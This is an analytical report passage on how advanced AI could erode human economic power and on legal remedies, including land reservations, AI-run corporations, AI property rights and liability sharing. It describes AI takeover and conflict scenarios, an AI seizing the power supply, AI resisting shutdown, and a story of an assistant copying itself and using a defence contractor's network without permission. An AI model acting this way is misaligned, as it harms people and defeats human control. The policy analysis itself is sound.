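Past resistance has had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when their strike won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička suggests that the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may organise better than earlier workers did. But the writers won partly because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage.

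Jedlička allows that resistance could turn violent or fail. People whose jobs depend on AI might join its owners in a powerful bloc, and conflict between that bloc and opponents of AI could do great damage. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's welfare systems may soften the effect of lost jobs, while China's government can control the technology and the public debate about it. These differences make a single, worldwide decline less likely, unless competition forces the more protective countries to copy the others.

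### Measuring the trend

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If taxes on AI companies pushed that share towards the share some states get from oil or minerals, they would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

| Country or group | Source of revenue | Approximate share of state revenue |
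|---|---|---|
| OECD average, 2022 | Corporate taxes | 11.5% |
| Norway | Oil | 30% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Mining | 33% |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% |

Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have almost the same share, yet Norwegians are among the richest people in the world and most Congolese are among the poorest. The share measures how little a government depends on taxing its people's work, but not how it treats them. A rising share could even be a good sign if the government used the money to replace lost wages.

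Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic way to take those decisions back. Evidence that officials rely heavily on AI supports only one step of the argument for permanent disempowerment, and each further step needs its own evidence.

A benefits office that uses AI to decide 95% of its claims could test whether its staff can still do the work without it. The office could switch the system off for a week and record how many claims staff decide and how many of those decisions are correct. If staff could handle half the claims in the first year but only a tenth five years later, the office would have lost much of its ability to take the work back, even though AI still decided 95% of claims.

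## Rules that could secure a human share

Governments that can still act could use rules to keep some resources under human control. Korinek lists three options for a future in which people and machines compete for land and energy: guaranteeing everyone a subsistence income, reserving some property for people, or steering the development of technology. Others have proposed rules on what AI systems may own, where they may trade and who pays when they cause harm.

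### A guaranteed income

A guaranteed income would let people survive even if machines did the same work for less than people need to buy food. It would not make land or energy less scarce, so the payment would have to keep up with the price of the resources machines also use.

Whether a government payment continues to cover a household's needs depends on which prices the government uses to adjust it. Korinek expects prices to fall faster for the things machines need than for the things people need. Suppose a household spends 40% of its income on housing and energy and 60% on manufactured goods. If housing and energy double in price and manufactured goods halve, the household needs 10% more money to live as before. But if housing and energy make up only 10% of all spending in a machine-dominated economy, the general price level falls by 35%. A government that cut the payment by 35% would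 leave the household with about 59% of what it needs.

### Steering technology

Steering technological development would reduce competition between people and machines. A government could fund chips that use less electricity, or software that helps nurses instead of replacing them.

More efficient chips can still increase total electricity use. If new chips need half as much electricity per calculation, but the lower price leads customers to buy three times as much computing, electricity use rises by 50%. Governments also have to guess which inventions will help workers, and companies abroad can develop whatever one country discourages.

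### Reserving land and energy

Reserving land for people acts directly on the fixed factor. Its cost depends on whether people must use the land themselves or may lease it out. In the earlier example with 100 plots, 100 people and machines that do nine times as much work as the people, suppose that people own only the reserved plots and each person needs one unit of output a year.

| Rule for the reserved plots | Plots reserved | Total output | Income per person |
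|---|---|---|---|
| No reservation | 0 | 501 | 0.35 |
| Only people may work on them | 20 | 497 | 0.62 |
| Only people may work on them | 50 | 459 | 0.81 |
| Only people may work on them | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| People may lease them out for machines to use | 20 | 501 | 0.65 |
| People may lease them out for machines to use | 50 | 501 | 1.10 |

If only people may work on the reserved land, they need all 100 plots to reach subsistence, and the economy shrinks to the size it had without machines. If they may lease it out, about 43 plots are enough and no output is lost. But people who lease out all their land have nowhere to live, and they depend on their tenants to keep paying. A workable reservation would probably include some land for homes and more to earn rent.

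The right to sell would undermine a reservation, because patient AI systems could offer prices that people would gladly accept. The law would have to ban long leases paid in advance as well as sales, because for someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, 99 years of rent is worth more than 99% of the value of owning the land forever. It would also have to stop people from borrowing against future rent. These limits would hurt anyone who urgently needed a large sum, for example to pay for medical treatment.

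A public trust could hold the land, refuse to sell it and give every newborn a share of the rent. But a government that controlled the trust would have an income that did not depend on its citizens, like that of an oil state. Giving each person a plot they could not sell would spread control more widely, but someone would have to divide the land again as people were born and died.

Reserving electricity for households can leave capacity idle. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt grid reserves 300 megawatts for households, which use 180 on average. If nobody else may use the unused part of the reserve, an average of 120 megawatts, or 12% of the grid, is idle. Data centres could use it under contracts that let the grid operator cut them off when households need the power. In west London, reserved capacity would have let large housing schemes connect without waiting behind data centres.

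### What the law allows in 2026

AI systems are property in 2026. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under American law, an AI system cannot make an enforceable contract, and that its owner may delete it or take whatever it earns.

The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review article lists a Tennessee bill as pending, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* lists it as passed. Both articles say it is too early for a permanent decision.

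An Ohio bill would prohibit AI systems from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. By March 2026 the bill had not got past a House committee, according to the Ohio Legislature.

Laws that keep AI from becoming an owner do little to stop it from acting as a manager, because a human director can approve whatever the software recommends. Delaware requires company directors to be human, but *How to Count AIs* points out that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software.

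Lawmakers could also treat an AI system as a legal person, as they do a company. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that they could then choose which rights and duties to give it. But they would have to decide what counts as the "person", since one AI system may run on servers in several countries.

### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* proposes a solution to this problem, the algorithmic corporation, which people would own and AI would run. The paper illustrates the need with a story set in 2030, in which a phone assistant offers to speed up its owner's internet connection and the owner accepts. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult AI agents from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell the owner that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist,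 and nobody admits to running another of them.

Under the proposal, AI agents that take significant actions would have to act through a registered company with named human owners. The company's AI manager would hold a digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with these permissions would legally be the company's act, so victims would know whom to sue. Businesses that dealt with unregistered agents could share liability for any harm those agents caused.

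The threat of losing resources is meant to make the AI careful. Whatever its goals, it needs computing power to pursue them, and a company that pays too much in damages cannot buy any. The company could also lose its money if the manager gave too much authority to an agent with different goals. Companies that made such mistakes would tend to go bankrupt, leaving the companies whose agents worked together.

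This threat is weak if the company has little to lose. Suppose a shortcut earns £50,000 but has a 1% chance of causing £10 million of damage. The expected damage is £100,000, so a company that could pay in full would avoid the shortcut. A company with only £200,000 has an expected loss of £2,000, so it would take it. The proposal limits owners' liability to what they have invested, although courts could make them pay more if they had left the company with too little money. Compulsory insurance would also help.

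Owners could also take out the profits as dividends, leaving the AI with less to protect. *How to Count AIs* suggests that owners might reward a successful AI manager by letting it spend some of the company's assets on its own goals. This would move the AI from managing assets toward owning them.

Liability also does not limit lawful competition. An AI-run company can lose its assets for defrauding a family, but not for outbidding the family for a house. If careless companies go bankrupt, the survivors may be even better at outbidding people.

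### Contracts and property for AI itself

Salib and Goldstein, who also helped to write the corporate proposal, would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They aim to prevent a violent conflict with AI whose goals differ from ours. They argue that legal duties alone would not restrain an AI system that expects its owner to switch it off, because it would have nothing to lose by breaking rules.

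They illustrate the danger with invented payoffs. If people and AI leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 units. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

Trade could make peace worth more to each side than a successful surprise attack. If each exchange gives both sides three units, 1,667 exchanges give each side more than the 5,000 units it could gain by such an attack. An agreement not to fight could not achieve this, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. Courts can enforce small contracts, such as one to supply computing power in return for a vaccine. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, so each has to convince the other that it won't attack.

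The calculation treats future gains as equal to present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only if the two sides are patient enough. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, the total cannot exceed 5,000, however many exchanges they make. With daily exchanges, value falls by about 20% a year at that rate, but with monthly exchanges it falls by only 0.7%.

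Trade also lasts only if AI systems have a reason to buy human work, and that depends on which resources are scarce. Suppose a server needs repair. Supporting a person who can do the job takes 50 kilowatt-hours of energy. A robot uses only 10 kilowatt-hours but also needs two hours of computing on an advanced chip.

| What is scarce | Energy per kilowatt-hour | Chip time per hour | Cost of the person | Cost of the robot |
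|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | £0.20 | £30 | £10 | £62 |
| Energy | £2.00 | £1 | £100 | £22 |

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is weakest where people and AI compete for the same fixed resource. AI gains by hiring people when chips are scarce, but Salib and Goldstein accept that when energy is scarce, AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

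Peace could also leave people with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both could accept an equal split. But if AI had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 72% from fighting and people would expect 8%. A peaceful agreement could then leave people with between 8% and 28%.

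Salib and Goldstein would not give AI a right to copy itself, improve its own abilities or keep its activities private. They would also forbid it to buy weapons or political influence. Penalties would reflect how much a violation helped an AI system escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

They acknowledge that an AI system people could still defeat might use its wealth to become unbeatable, but they answer that without rights, conflict with it would be almost certain anyway. If people could instead control the system, or decide not to build it, giving it property would create a danger they might have avoided.

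They would still rather grant rights too early than too late, because they expect people to unite against AI after a failed takeover, whatever rights it had. But a gradual transfer of land and capital might never produce an event that united people.

### Would ownership by AI speed up the loss of wealth?

Property rights could speed up the growth of the AI-owned part of the economy, because they would protect the gains of an AI system that reinvested everything it earned. *How to Count AIs* replies that the income from automation might otherwise go to a few technology companies, while governments could tax AI-run corporations and redistribute the money. This argument supports companies with human owners, who can also collect dividends, better than it supports AI systems owning property themselves.

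Taxing AI systems' income enough to stop the shift could make peace harder to keep. In the earlier example where AI's capital grew by 5% a year and people's by 2%, a 60% tax on AI's income would keep both shares constant if people spent the proceeds. But AI systems in Salib and Goldstein's model stay peaceful because they can keep what they gain from trade, and a higher tax weakens that incentive.

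### Separate markets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests keeping AI agents' trade partly separate from the human economy. Agents could use a special currency to buy computing power, data or priority in a queue. Regulators would control its exchange for ordinary money, so a crash in the agents' markets would be less likely to wipe out people's savings.

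Every user could start with the same amount of this currency, which would stop rich people's agents from simply outbidding everyone else's. Ideally, nobody would prefer what another user's agent had bought. But better agents would still have an advantage. An agent that negotiates prices 20% lower can buy as much with 100 credits as its rival can with 125.

Agents that used a separate currency would still draw electricity from the same grid that serves homes. To protect a human share, regulators would also have to limit what agents and their operators could buy. They might, for example, let agents trade time in existing data centres but not bid for land or new grid connections.

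Tomašev and colleagues note that a completely sealed market would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They stress that no single company or government can decide how separate the markets are. A company that let its agents trade freely would probably attract more customers, so others would feel pressure to do the same.

### Who pays when AI makes mistakes

People can also lose resources because they have to pay for AI's mistakes. Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, argues that cooperation between people and AI can be stable only if institutions share out the risk that remains. Relying on AI is worthwhile if:

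value of AI's advice − cost of using it − expected loss left with people > 0

In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, the court could penalize a lawyer who had relied on false information from a chatbot, and did so, but had no way to penalize the chatbot.

Suppose an AI's advice on a case is worth £200 to a lawyer and takes £50 worth of time to use. It also has a 1% chance of causing a £30,000 loss, which is an expected loss of £300.

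| Who pays for mistakes | Chance of a mistake | Net value to the lawyer | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | 1% | −£150 | −£150 |
| The lawyer and the AI company equally | 1% | £0 | −£150 |
| The lawyer and the AI company equally | 0.4% | £90 | £30 |

Sharing the loss helps the lawyer but benefits society only if it leads to fewer mistakes. Codreanu therefore also proposes records that nobody can alter, a named person with the authority to stop a system, and human approval of irreversible decisions. Nobody has tested the framework as a whole, and it assumes that institutions are rational and able to carry it out. Codreanu acknowledges that many are not, and that small organisations may be unable to afford the monitoring.

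Companies also have a financial reason to avoid such rules. Codreanu uses the term "structural defectors" for organisations that save money on oversight and leave users to bear the risk. If customers cannot tell the difference, these organisations can charge less than careful competitors.

### Rules under competition

States face similar pressure. In the earlier example, a state that reserves half of its land for human workers would produce 8% less than an otherwise identical neighbour without that rule. Companies can also move, and the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has warned that those run by algorithms could register wherever the rules are weakest.

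*How to Count AIs* replies that governments can impose rules on anyone who wants to sell in their markets or buy computing power. This works better for large countries. If the rules cost a company £20 million a year, it will obey them to keep £300 million of annual profit in a large market, but it will leave a country where it makes £10 million in profit. Small countries would therefore need to act together. The Basel Accords, which set common standards for banks, show that international agreement is possible, though usually slow.

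A large market would also lose influence if people stopped being important customers, because a company that sold mostly to machines would lose little revenue by giving up its human customers. Controlling the supply of chips or electricity might then be more effective, as long as people still ran the factories and power stations.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that AI systems would trust people to respect a right not to be switched off, because honouring it would burden people and bring them little in return. Promises made to people have the same problem. If machines or a few human owners controlled the economy, paying everyone a subsistence income would only cost them money, and they would gain by stopping. Trade is easier to sustain because both sides benefit, but only while people have something of value to AI systems.

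People could protect themselves by keeping the power to punish AI systems that break their promises. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI far more than people. But whoever controlled such a system could also threaten everyone who depended on AI.
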